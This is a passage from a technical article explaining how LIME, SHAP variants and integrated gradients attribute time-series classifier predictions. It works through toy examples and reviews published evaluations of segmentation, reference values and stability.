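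g(a, b, c) = −0.08 + 0.00a + 0.67b + 0.27c.

Each coefficient is a weighted average of the effect of restoring its segment. Series that contain segment C carry two thirds of the total weight. Restoring B raises the classifier's output by 0.80 if C is present and by 0.40 if it is not, so B's coefficient is (2/3 × 0.80) + (1/3 × 0.40) = 0.67. Restoring C raises the output by 0.40 if B is present and has no effect otherwise, so C's coefficient is 0.27. Segment A correctly gets a coefficient of zero.

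| B | C | Classifier | Surrogate | Surrogate minus classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.59 | +0.09 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | +0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.08 | −0.18 |

The surrogate returns 0.86 for the prediction it is meant to explain, which is actually 0.90. It gives B a single effect, but B's true effect depends on C. The best fit is therefore too low when B and C are both present or both missing, and too high when only one is present. Its intercept, −0.08, is not a possible probability.

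The same compromise explains why the coefficients add up to 0.93 although the classifier's output rose by only 0.80. Their sum is the rise in the surrogate's output, from −0.08 to 0.86. The surrogate starts 0.18 below the classifier and ends 0.04 below it, so it rises about 0.13 more. LIME's objective doesn't require the coefficients to add up to the change in the classifier's output.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits its samples. A common measure is R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) define fidelity as R² in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*. Here R² is 0.89 over the eight masks. The remaining error comes entirely from the echo depending on the knock, which R² alone doesn't show.

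A tighter limit on complexity hides more of the classifier's behaviour. If the explanation may contain only one segment, LIME keeps B with a coefficient of 0.67, drops C and predicts 0.77 for the intact series. The segment boundaries also affect what the explanation shows. If one segment covered both the knock and the echo, its coefficient would be 0.80 and the fit would be perfect, but the explanation would not show that the knock alone is enough for an output of 0.50.

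### Which series count as near

The kernel width changes the attributions even when the samples stay the same:

| Weight factor per removed segment | σ | B | C | Sum | Surrogate's value for the intact series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 1.13 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With a narrow kernel, LIME's result approaches that of removing one segment at a time from the intact series, which is 0.80 for B and 0.40 for C. A very wide kernel gives all combinations the same weight. The narrow kernel describes the classifier's behaviour close to x more accurately, but the fit then depends on very few samples. If a series has 20 segments and each removal halves the weight, a sample with half its segments missing has less than a thousandth of the intact series' weight. A width that works for three segments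 is therefore unlikely to work for 20.

Tiny weights cause a further problem when the surrogate is fitted with ridge regression, which many implementations use instead of Lasso. Ridge adds a penalty on squared coefficients to the weighted error. If the weights are small, the error term is small too, and the penalty dominates. If each removal in the toy example cuts the weight to a hundredth, a ridge penalty of strength 1 reduces B's score from 0.80 to 0.008. Tran and colleagues list this shrinkage towards zero as one of three faults of LIME on time series. The second is that many samples lie far from the series being explained. The third occurs when all samples fall in the same class, as they did on Chinatown, a dataset of pedestrian counts. The regression then has no variation to fit, so every segment gets a score of zero.

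How to measure distance is a separate choice. Counting removed segments is simple but ignores their contents. For example, the series (4, 4, 8, 4, 4, 4) can again be split into three segments, with its mean of 4.67 as the reference value. Removing the first segment moves the series by a Euclidean distance of only 0.94, while removing the second, which contains the peak, moves it by 3.40. By segment count, both altered series are equally close to the original. Measuring the distance between the series themselves corrects this, but it gives the least weight to samples without the peak, which are needed to tell whether the peak matters.

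Euclidean distance also compares values only at the same time step. Between (0, 0, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0, 0, 0), whose peaks are one step apart, it is 5.66. Between the first of these and a completely flat series of zeros it is only 4, so the series without a peak counts as nearer. Dynamic time warping allows for such shifts. It matches the points of two series in order, letting one point match several neighbours, and looks for the cheapest matching:

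DTW(x, x′)² = min over matchings of Σ (xᵢ − x′ⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over the matched pairs (i, j). The first and last points of the two series must match each other, and no matching may go backwards in time. The distance to the shifted peak is now 0, and to the flat series it is still 4. Zhao and colleagues consider this the more accurate measure of locality because it ignores shifts in time. That is only an advantage if the classifier ignores them as well. When two classes differ in the delay before a peak, dynamic time warping can treat a member of the wrong class as a close neighbour.

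Software such as DIANNA, a library of explanation methods, lets the user choose the distance measure. DIANNA offers Euclidean distance and dynamic time warping, but its default is cosine distance, which compares the proportions between values and ignores their overall size, so it treats (1, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 4) as identical. A more basic problem, raised in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025), is that "local" could mean close in time or similar in recent history.

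### TS-MULE and LIMESegment

*TS-MULE* and LIMESegment both try to improve on the equal segments of LEFTIST, the first adaptation of LIME to time series.

*TS-MULE* was built for forecasting, where the output is a future value instead of a class. Several of its segmentation procedures use the matrix profile, which records the distance from each window of a series to the most similar other window. One procedure, "slopes", cuts where this distance changes most sharply. Two others, based on "bins", group stretches in which the distance is similar. A fourth converts the series into SAX letters and cuts wherever the letter changes, so that aaabbaccc gives four segments. It adds letters to the alphabet until there are about as many segments as the user wants. A fifth makes each segment about 2.7 times as long as the one before.

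*TS-MULE* tested the segmentations on three forecasting datasets with three neural networks. It replaced the highest-ranked time points with zeros and divided the relative change in forecast error by the change after random replacements, so a score above 1 means the explanation did better than chance. On hourly road traffic, with inputs of 72 time steps, slopes scored 3.39 for a convolutional network and 9.29 for a recurrent one, but only 0.18 for a plain network without either structure. The segments of growing length scored below 1 for all three. Equal segments worked well on the shorter inputs of 24 steps. *TS-MULE* calls these results preliminary and suggests that the plain network's poor forecasts may explain its low scores. The tests included no classifiers, so they provide little evidence about which segmentation suits classification.

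Sivill and Flach designed LIMESegment for classifiers and organised it around three questions: what a meaningful part of a series is, how to alter a series realistically, and which series are its neighbours. They answer the first with nearest-neighbour segmentation, described above.

For the second, LIMESegment derives the replacement values from the series itself. According to a lecture from the University of Würzburg, the method uses a short-time Fourier transform to select a frequency that persists throughout the series, converts it back into a series and fills the gaps with the result. *Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks for Pre-Symptomatic Pathogen Exposure Detection* (Richards, 2023), a student report that applies LIMESegment to data from wearable devices, describes the selected frequency as one that is strong and varies little over time. The method thus replaces a removed heartbeat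 with a steady background wave. This is more plausible than a row of zeros, but if the classifier relies on that wave, removing a segment leaves the evidence in place.

The method computes the weights from dynamic time warping, then fits a ridge regression to get the coefficients. According to the Würzburg lecture, there is no theoretical analysis of the method yet.

Sivill and Flach report that LIMESegment outperforms earlier adaptations of LIME on various classification tasks. Tran and colleagues compared LIMESegment with their own method, InteDisUX, and also tested LEFTIST and a 2021 adaptation of LIME for heartbeats. They again measured faithfulness by reversing the top-ranked segment. Of the three LIME methods, LIMESegment had the highest faithfulness score on 10 of the 12 datasets and was the most robust to noise on 11.

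LIMESegment's advantage varied greatly. On Chinatown, it scored 0.333 and the other two less than 0.01. It also came first on GunPointOldVersusYoung, but scored only 0.013, which means that reversing its top segment barely affected the classifier. Reversal also misses symmetrical patterns, since a symmetrical peak stays the same when reversed. Tran and colleagues find that the new weights fix the shrinking coefficients, but that many samples still lie far from the original series.

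LIMESegment handles only one channel at a time, so *Using a Local Surrogate Model to Interpret Temporal Shifts* (2024) rejected it for a study of yearly data with several variables. Richards instead adapted the code to multiple channels.

### Variation between runs

Because LIME draws its masks at random, two runs on the same series can disagree. Suppose that two runs on the toy classifier each draw only four masks:

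| Masks drawn (A, B, C) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111, 011, 101, 110 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 111, 010, 001, 000 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Both surrogates fit their four samples perfectly. In the second run, A is present only when B and C are both present, so the regression attributes their interaction to A, even though the classifier doesn't use A.

Larger samples reduce such accidents but don't always remove them. *S-LIME* (2021) explained one prediction from a table of breast cancer data 100 times, drawing 1,000 samples each time and keeping the five most important features. Only three features appeared consistently. Lasso adds to the problem because a small change in the samples can decide which of two similar features it keeps. *BayLIME* (2020) measures agreement between runs with Kendall's W, which is 0 when the rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. W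 can be high even when the weights differ a lot between runs. For example, weights of (0.67, 0.27) and (0.40, 0.39) rank the segments in the same order.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) calculates how many samples are enough for a variant of LIME that adds normal noise to every value instead of masking segments. Halving the permitted error requires four times as many samples, and the number grows slightly faster than the number of features. In the paper's experiments, far fewer samples were enough. The paper also proves that, with enough samples, nearby inputs get similar explanations, and that wider noise strengthens this guarantee. However, with wider noise the explanation describes a larger region around the series.

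*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) mentions fixing the random seed as a way to make LIME consistent. Every run then gives the same answer, but fixing the seed doesn't make that answer more accurate. Anyone who repeated the second run above with its seed would find A important every time. *OptiLIME* (2020) discusses a method that avoids random sampling by using only training examples near the one being explained, and warns that the surrogate may be poor where such examples are scarce.

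A simpler solution is to divide the series into a few segments and query the classifier on every mask. With ten segments there are 1,024 masks, so this takes about as many queries as the 1,000 samples in *S-LIME* and leaves no sampling error, provided the replacement values are fixed. With 20 segments there are over a million masks, so sampling becomes necessary again.

Unrealistic samples are another suspected source of instability. *SEGAL time series classification* (2024) shows that the usual ways of altering a multivariate series carry a high risk of producing out-of-distribution neighbours. To address this, it combines a generative model with weights that adapt to the data, so the user doesn't have to set a kernel width. An earlier version, *An initial step towards stable explanations for multivariate time series classifiers*, used a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to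 compress series and generate new ones like them. The earlier paper reports more stable explanations on real datasets.

### Variation between overlapping windows

Monitoring systems often classify a long recording in overlapping windows. One would expect the part that two windows share to receive similar attributions in both. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* warns that LIME's explanation can change drastically from one time step to the next even if the classifier is stable, but gives no measurements.

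Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) measured this in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, though not for LIME. The most similar method they tested was feature ablation, which replaces parts of the input and records the change in output. They placed each series at the beginning, middle or end of a longer window, filled the rest with noise, and used Kendall's τ to compare how the explanations ranked the same points. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

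Across five datasets, the average agreement for feature ablation ranged from 0.53 to 0.87 for an LSTM, from −0.03 to 0.25 for a convolutional network, and from −0.11 to 0.09 for a transformer. Balestra and colleagues attribute the LSTM's higher agreement to its reliance on the last time steps, which receive high scores wherever the series is, so the result is weaker evidence for the explanation method than it seems. Low agreement doesn't always mean the explanation method is poor, because a classifier may actually use different points when a pattern moves. LIME's sampling error would add to any variation from the classifier.

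### Other surrogates

Even a perfectly stable linear surrogate can't represent an interaction, but a decision tree can. For the toy classifier, a tree that splits first on whether B is present and then on whether C is present has three leaves, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90, and reproduces all eight outputs exactly. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use neural decision trees, which start as ordinary trees and then have their yes-or-no splits softened so that gradient methods can adjust them. They tested these trees on tabular data, not time series, and found that they fitted the classifier's outputs more closely than the usual surrogates but needed more computation.

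*Which LIME should I trust?* sorts the problems that such variants address into five groups: locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. Improving one often worsens another. More samples make the explanation more stable but slower to compute. Using a tree as the simple model improves the fit, but a tree doesn't give each segment a single number to colour on a saliency map.

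## How SHAP divides a prediction among the parts of a series

SHAP divides the toy classifier's 0.80 rise in output exactly among the parts of the series, whereas LIME's coefficients add up to 0.93. It uses a rule from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a group's earnings among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains the rule with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is a weighted average of the extra profit from adding that employee to each possible group of colleagues. SHAP treats the parts of a series as the employees and the classifier's output as the profit, and it replaces absent parts with reference values.

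### Averaging over every order

Restoring segment C in the toy example adds 0.40 to the output if B is already there, and nothing if it isn't. The credit for C therefore depends on the order in which the segments return. The Shapley value is the average over all orders, of which three segments have six:

| Order of return | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
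| A, C, B | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The averages add up to 0.80. SHAP credits B with the 0.40 that it adds by itself and splits the other 0.40, which requires both B and C, equally between them.

Different orders often repeat the same comparison, so the usual formula groups them by the set S of parts that are already present when part i returns:

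φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here d is the number of parts, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the output when only the parts in S keep their original values. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. For segment B, this share is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for {A}, 1/6 for {C} and 1/3 for {A, C}. B adds 0.40 to the output for the first two sets and 0.80 for the other two, so the weighted sum is again 0.60.

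### What the rule guarantees

Game theorists justify the formula by four classic properties, or axioms, listed below. *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (2024) states all of them except symmetry.

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the intact series and the output for the fully replaced one.
- Symmetry: two parts that add the same amount to every combination of other parts get the same attribution.
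- Dummy: a part that never changes the output gets zero, as segment A does.
- Additivity: if a classifier's output is the sum of two models' outputs, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Software can therefore explain a forest of decision trees one tree at a time.

Only the Shapley value has all four. Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a different list, which includes efficiency, which they call "local accuracy", and adds consistency. Consistency means that if a classifier changes so that a part adds at least as much as before to every combination, its attribution must not fall. For example, if retraining raised the joint effect of knock and echo from 0.40 to 0.50, C's attribution would rise from 0.20 to 0.25. Lundberg and Lee conclude that any other method that gives each part one additive score must violate local accuracy, consistency or both, and LIME's total of 0.93 violates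 local accuracy.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people find the division natural. In one puzzle, a patient's sickness score is 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, the first symptom counted adds 5 and the second subtracts 3, so each symptom's Shapley value, which averages over the two possible orders, is 1. Thirty people divided this score between the symptoms, and 52 divided a prize among three men. Their answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tested. This supports the rule as a way of sharing credit in puzzles with two or three parts, but it doesn't show that a SHAP map of a heartbeat is easy to understand.

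### The same values from LIME's regression

KernelSHAP obtains Shapley values by fitting LIME's linear surrogate with particular weights. It drops the penalty on complexity and gives a mask that keeps k of the d parts the weight

π(k) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ],

where C(d, k) is the number of masks that keep exactly k parts. The weight is infinite for k = 0 and k = d, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on the fully replaced series and on the intact one. In practice, the software builds these two conditions into the regression as constraints.

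For the toy classifier, the constraints set the intercept to 0.10 and make the three coefficients add up to 0.80. The other six masks all have weight 1/3. The best fit is

g(a, b, c) = 0.10 + 0.00a + 0.60b + 0.20c,

whose coefficients are the Shapley values. This surrogate is exact at both ends, but 0.20 too high whenever only one of B and C is present. LIME's surrogate with σ ≈ 1.20 is never more than 0.18 off. KernelSHAP guarantees the total, not a closer fit in between.

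KernelSHAP and LIME also weight altered series differently. With ten segments, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to a mask that keeps nine segments, about 0.0014 to a mask that keeps five, and 0.1 again to a mask that keeps only one. LIME's weights only decrease as more segments are removed. KernelSHAP therefore relies heavily on nearly empty series, which are usually the least realistic.

In the toy example, LIME with an unlimited kernel width, which weights all samples equally, also gave 0.60 and 0.20. But the two methods disagree when three parts interact. If a classifier returns 1 when A, B and C are all present and 0 otherwise, the Shapley value of each part is 1/3, while LIME with equal weights gives each part 1/4, for a total of 0.75 instead of 1.

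### Sampling, gradients, layers and trees

A series with many parts has too many combinations to try them all, so Shapley sampling draws a random order, restores the parts one by one and records how much each changes the output. One pass through d parts takes d + 1 queries, and the contributions always add up to the difference between the first and last outputs. Some versions draw separate orders for each part, which means they can reuse fewer outputs but can devote more queries to the parts whose contributions vary most.

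Following each order with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation. In the toy example, B contributes 0.40 in the order A, B, C and 0.80 in the order C, B, A, which average to the correct 0.60. An order and its reverse give exact contributions whenever parts interact only in pairs.

Chen and colleagues compared sampling methods on three tabular datasets, using tree models for which they could compute the true Shapley values. A version of KernelSHAP that pairs each mask with its opposite converged fastest with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, adaptive methods, which concentrate on the most variable features, did better. Adding 100 irrelevant features to the smallest dataset affected these methods least. A long series explained point by point probably resembles the dataset with added irrelevant features, since many of its points may hardly matter.

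GradientSHAP needs the classifier's gradients. It draws a reference series r at random from a background set, picks a random point on the straight line from r to x, and multiplies the gradient there by the distance between the two series. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) gives the formula under the name "expected gradients":

φᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ at r + α(x − r) ],

where E is the average over r and over α, which is uniform between 0 and 1. One gradient computation serves all time points at once, so the number of computations doesn't depend on the number of parts. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), the attributions on a synthetic dataset settled down after 100 to 200 reference samples. They add up to the gap between the output for x and the average output over the references, as *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to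 Input Changes* (2026) points out.

GradientSHAP doesn't always converge to the Shapley value. For a classifier that returns b²c, with b = c = 1 and a reference of zero for both, each input has a Shapley value of 0.50 because neither has any effect without the other. GradientSHAP gives 0.67 for b and 0.33 for c, because b is squared and therefore has the steeper slope.

DeepSHAP, which works backwards through a network's layers, originally compared the input with a single reference, the average input. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that the right way to use a set of reference series is to compute Shapley values against each one and average the results. DeepSHAP gives the same answer every time, but it only approximates the Shapley values of the whole network because it handles the network's components one by one.

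TreeSHAP uses the branches of decision trees to compute exact SHAP values without trying all combinations. This is very useful for a random forest trained directly on the values of a series, but less so for QUANT, a classifier that computes quantiles over many intervals and passes them to a collection of trees. TreeSHAP would attribute the prediction to those quantiles, and the user would still have to trace them back to time points.

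| Variant | What it needs | Cost of one explanation | Quality of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | Inputs and outputs | d + 1 queries for each order and reference series | Correct on average, but varies between runs |
| KernelSHAP | Inputs and outputs | One query for each mask and reference series, plus a regression | Exact with all masks; otherwise varies between runs |
| GradientSHAP | Gradients | One gradient for each sample | Varies between runs and may not approach the Shapley value |
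| DeepSHAP | The layers of a neural network | Grows with the network and the number of reference series | Repeatable but approximate |
| TreeSHAP | The structure of the trees | Grows with the trees and the number of reference series | Exact when fixed reference series supply the missing values |

### Keeping the number of parts small

A GunPoint recording has 150 points, and trying all 2¹⁵⁰ subsets of them at a million queries per second would take more than 10³¹ years. If the recording is divided into ten segments, there are only 1,024 subsets, which would take about a millisecond. The number of subsets grows quickly with the number of channels. If each of the six channels in BasicMotions has its own ten segments, there are 60 parts and about 10¹⁸ subsets, which would take about 36,000 years at the same speed.

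Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues (2022), in *WindowSHAP*, propose three ways of grouping time steps.

- Stationary WindowSHAP cuts every channel into windows of equal length.
- Sliding WindowSHAP divides each channel into the points inside one window and all the others, computes Shapley values, moves the window along and repeats. A point's attribution is the average over the windows that contain it, divided by the window length.
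- Dynamic WindowSHAP starts with the whole series as one window and halves any window whose value exceeds a threshold. It stops when no window exceeds the threshold or when it reaches a maximum number of windows.

The dynamic version concentrates its queries where the attribution is large, but it does not divide a window if the effects of its two halves cancel out. Nayebi and colleagues consider cancellation between neighbouring points an advantage because it removes noise from the explanation. That is reasonable for random fluctuations of a few points, but not for two real patterns with opposite effects. The published rule also compares the signed attribution with the threshold, so it never divides a window that strongly lowers the output.

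Nayebi and colleagues tested the three versions on recurrent networks for hospital data, using 50 patients or recordings from each of three datasets. The largest inputs had 62 variables over 120 hours, or 7,440 values. KernelSHAP needed about 90 gigabytes of memory and 104 seconds to explain one of these predictions. Merging ten neighbouring hours cut the computing time by 80%. The time fell by far less than the number of possible combinations because KernelSHAP samples only a limited number of them.

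Nayebi and colleagues judged the explanations by altering the top-ranked points and measuring how much the network's error grew. On recordings of pressure inside the skull and other vital signs, the error grew more than twice as much with the best WindowSHAP explanations as with the older methods. On hospital records of brain injuries, WindowSHAP and its competitor TimeSHAP performed about equally well. On intensive-care data, KernelSHAP did slightly better in one of the two tests. Tuning may explain part of WindowSHAP's advantage over KernelSHAP, because WindowSHAP had several settings that a grid search could tune and KernelSHAP had none.

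*TimeSHAP* (2020) adapts KernelSHAP to recurrent networks and can score channels, time steps or single values. To reduce computation, it divides a series into an older and a more recent stretch and computes exact Shapley values for the two, which requires only four combinations. If the older stretch scores below a chosen tolerance, the method treats it as a single part. Merging the oldest 80 of 100 steps leaves 21 parts, or about two million combinations instead of 10³⁰. Nayebi and colleagues object that the early steps aren't always the least important. When an anomaly occurs near the start, the older stretch keeps its high score and there is little to merge.

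The comparison of one stretch with everything else also works for any segment. Its value is

φ = ½ [ v(all) − v(all others) ] + ½ [ v(segment only) − v(none) ].

For segment B in the toy example, the shortcut gives ½ × 0.80 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.60, and for C it gives ½ × 0.40 + 0 = 0.20, both equal to the full Shapley values. The match again depends on parts interacting only in pairs. If an output of 1 requires all three segments, the shortcut gives each segment ½, for a total of 1.5 instead of 1. *From Local to Global Explainability in Time Series Classification* (Skandali, 2026) builds SegSHAP on this shortcut. SegSHAP finds segments by change-point detection and can split the highest-scoring ones further. Skandali compares it with the method in *TSHAP* (Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2025), which also aims to compute fast, exact values for time series.

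Other methods restrict the combinations or enlarge the parts. L-Shapley and C-Shapley only combine a part with its neighbours, so they would miss interactions between distant parts, such as a knock and an echo that arrives much later. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) first groups channels that depend on each other, then detects change points within each group, so a part might be three acceleration channels during one second. *ShapeX* computes Shapley values for stretches that resemble learned shapelets.

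### Why correlation over time produces two answers

The Shapley formula needs v(S), the output when only the parts in S are known, and there are several ways to define it. One is to copy the missing parts from a single reference series. Another is to draw them from the training data without regard to the known parts and average the outputs, which gives what Chen and colleagues call marginal Shapley values. A third is to draw only values that are plausible given the known parts, which gives conditional Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional version, but in practice approximate it by treating the parts as independent.

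The marginal and conditional versions of v(S) agree only if the parts are in fact independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note. Neighbouring time points rarely are. Suppose that two neighbouring points are always equal, and that half of all series contain (0, 0) and half (2, 2). A classifier returns 0.1 + 0.4x₁ and ignores x₂. For the series (2, 2), the two versions give:

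| What is known | Output, marginal | Output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| x₁ = 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| x₂ = 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Attribution of x₁** | **0.40** | **0.20** |
| **Attribution of x₂** | **0.00** | **0.20** |

The conditional version gives both points credit, because x₁ can be inferred from x₂. The marginal version gives x₂ no credit, because the classifier ignores it, but this calculation requires running the classifier on the impossible series (0, 2).

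The marginal and conditional attributions differ more as the correlation grows. Let both points follow a normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let the model return x₁. For the series (1, 1), the marginal attributions are 1 and 0. Given only x₂ = 1, the expected value of x₁ is ρ, so the conditional attributions are 1 − ρ/2 and ρ/2. At a correlation of 0.9, the point that the model uses receives 0.55 and the unused point receives 0.45. If the model used only one point in a smooth stretch of ten nearly identical points, conditional attribution would give that point only about a tenth of the credit.

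This is consistent with the dummy axiom, because the axiom refers to v(S), and x₂ does change v(S) in the conditional version. Chen and colleagues cite a model that predicts mortality without using body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still give the index high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model does use. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for debugging a model and conditional values for finding out what information its predictions depend on. Marginal values are better for finding out which time points a classifier uses, provided its outputs for unrealistic series aren't too erratic.

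Conditional values are also harder to compute. Hardly any training series will match the 75 remaining points of a half-replaced GunPoint recording, so the missing half has to come from a fitted distribution or a generative model. Using segments reduces the conflict because strongly correlated neighbours are replaced together, but points on either side of a segment boundary remain correlated.

### Does it matter where the segments begin and end?

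Papadeas and colleagues tested how segmentation and reference values affect SHAP explanations of time-series classifiers. They combined the eight segmentation methods listed earlier with four classifiers: MiniRocket, QUANT, a random forest and a residual network. The five datasets range from short recordings of gestures to long recordings of starlight.

| Dataset | Content | Channels | Time points | Classes |
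|---|---|---|---|---|
| GunPoint | Hand position | 1 | 150 | 2 |
| UWAVE | Hand acceleration | 3 | 315 | 8 |
| EOG | Electrical signals around the eye | 2 | 1,250 | 12 |
| KeplerLightCurves | Brightness of stars | 1 | 4,767 | 7 |
| MilitaryPress | Position of body parts during an exercise | 8 | 161 | 4 |

They estimated the Shapley values by sampling and used either zeros or the average training series as the reference. A larger background set would have multiplied the computation required, and in preliminary trials, using several randomly chosen training series as the reference improved the results only marginally.

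Two deletion tests measured the quality of the explanations. InterpretTime replaces a growing share of the positively attributed points and records how far the predicted class's probability falls. Papadeas and colleagues ran it with four kinds of replacement values. AUC Difference ranks points by the absolute size of their attributions and replaces them with values from the average of an opposing class. It measures how quickly the probability falls as the top-ranked points are replaced and how quickly it recovers as they are restored.

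For most pairs of dataset and classifier, neither the segmentation method nor the reference made much difference. Equal-length segments did at least as well as most alternatives and require no computation to find. One reason is that the other methods also often produced segments of fairly similar length on every dataset except KeplerLightCurves. The scores may also be too coarse to reflect small improvements in boundary placement.

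Binary, information gain and greedy Gaussian segmentation produced very uneven segments on KeplerLightCurves. With the residual network, these three methods ranked worst when the reference was zeros and InterpretTime filled the gaps with noise based on the whole dataset, but best when the reference was the training average and InterpretTime filled the gaps with an overall mean. Because the ranking reversed with the replacement values, it can't establish which segmentation is better in general.

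Papadeas and colleagues also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the method used to find them. This is plausible because two segments can't isolate a short pattern, wherever the boundary between them falls. But the published results compare methods and reference series without varying the number of segments alone. The evidence for using segments of equal length is therefore stronger than the evidence about how many to use.

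### Dividing by the length of a segment

Both deletion tests need a score for every time point, while SHAP gives one value per segment. If a segment with value φ_S contains |S| points and each point simply receives φ_S, the points add up to |S| × φ_S. The total is then too large by a factor of |S|, which breaks the efficiency property. Assigning each point

φ_S / |S|

restores it, because |S| such shares add up to φ_S again.

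Dividing a segment's SHAP value by its number of points, instead of copying the value to every point, can reverse a ranking. Suppose a segment of ten points has a value of 0.40 and a segment of two points has 0.20. Copying ranks the points of the long segment first. Dividing gives those points 0.04 each and the points of the short segment 0.10 each, so the short segment ranks first. A deletion test that replaces two points at a time will then start with the short segment, where two points account for 0.20. Two points of the long segment account for 0.08 if its effect is evenly spread.

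In the experiment, the correction improved the InterpretTime scores in the vast majority of cases. Gains were largest on EOG and KeplerLightCurves, which had the most uneven segments. The correction changes almost nothing when segments are equal in length, because every attribution shrinks by the same factor. It assumes that the points of a segment contribute equally. If a single spike in a long, quiet segment decides the class, the division lowers the spike's score along with the rest. Nayebi and colleagues had already used the same formula in WindowSHAP, although Papadeas and colleagues present the correction as new.

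### Where the two tests disagreed

The two metrics conflicted most clearly for MiniRocket on GunPoint. The training average did better as the reference under AUC Difference for all eight segmentations, while zeros did better under InterpretTime. Papadeas and colleagues traced the conflict to InterpretTime's assumption that accuracy falls towards chance as more of a series is replaced. With the explanations based on the training average, accuracy dipped slightly and then rose again, so the InterpretTime score stayed near zero.

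For MiniRocket on MilitaryPress, a reference of zeros scored better on InterpretTime with two of the metric's four kinds of replacement, and the training average scored better with the other two. On AUC Difference, the training average scored better throughout. For the residual network on KeplerLightCurves, the references scored about the same on AUC Difference. On InterpretTime, zeros scored better when gaps were filled with the overall mean, and the training average scored better when they were filled with a local mean.

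Papadeas and colleagues conclude that the training average was the better reference in the few cases where the choice mattered because, they argue, it reflects typical data. But AUC Difference may favour the training average, since it replaces points with the average of an opposing class. On a dataset with two balanced classes, the training average lies halfway between the two class averages, so an explanation computed against it is already based on similar replacements.

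InterpretTime was designed for classifiers trained with artificial noise, which makes their response to corrupted series more predictable. Papadeas and colleagues left out the noise because it reduced the accuracy of the classifiers that aren't neural networks. They suspect that InterpretTime may be reliable only for neural networks, which tolerate it in training.

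## How integrated gradients works along a path from a reference series

Integrated gradients, like SHAP, divides the change in a classifier's output exactly among the parts of a series. It starts from a reference series, moves every value towards the observed series at the same rate, and adds up each value's influence on the output along the way. SHAP instead removes some parts and leaves others in place. Integrated gradients usually scores every time point in every channel.

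### Why one gradient is not enough

If raising the third value of a series by 0.01 while the others stay fixed raises the probability by 0.002, the gradient for that point is about 0.2. A neural network's software can compute the gradients for all points in one backward pass. For a linear classifier, the gradients are the weights, and each point's contribution is its weight times its value.

For other classifiers, the gradient describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the series. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem using a function of one input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x seems irrelevant, although increasing x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. The same often happens when a classifier is confident. If it already gives an infarction a probability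 of 0.999, slightly more or less evidence barely changes that probability, so a map of the gradients may be almost blank where the decisive pattern is.

### Adding up gradients along the path

Let r be the reference series and x the observed one. As α goes from 0 to 1, the series r + α(x − r) moves in a straight line from r to x. The attribution of point i is

φᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with α running from 0 to 1 and the gradient taken at r + α(x − r).

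The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is the distance the point travels. In the one-input example, with r = 0 and x = 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is therefore 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in output.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced steps:

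φᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − rᵢ) × (1/m) × Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ at r + (k/m)(x − r), with k running from 1 to m.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) used 100 steps.

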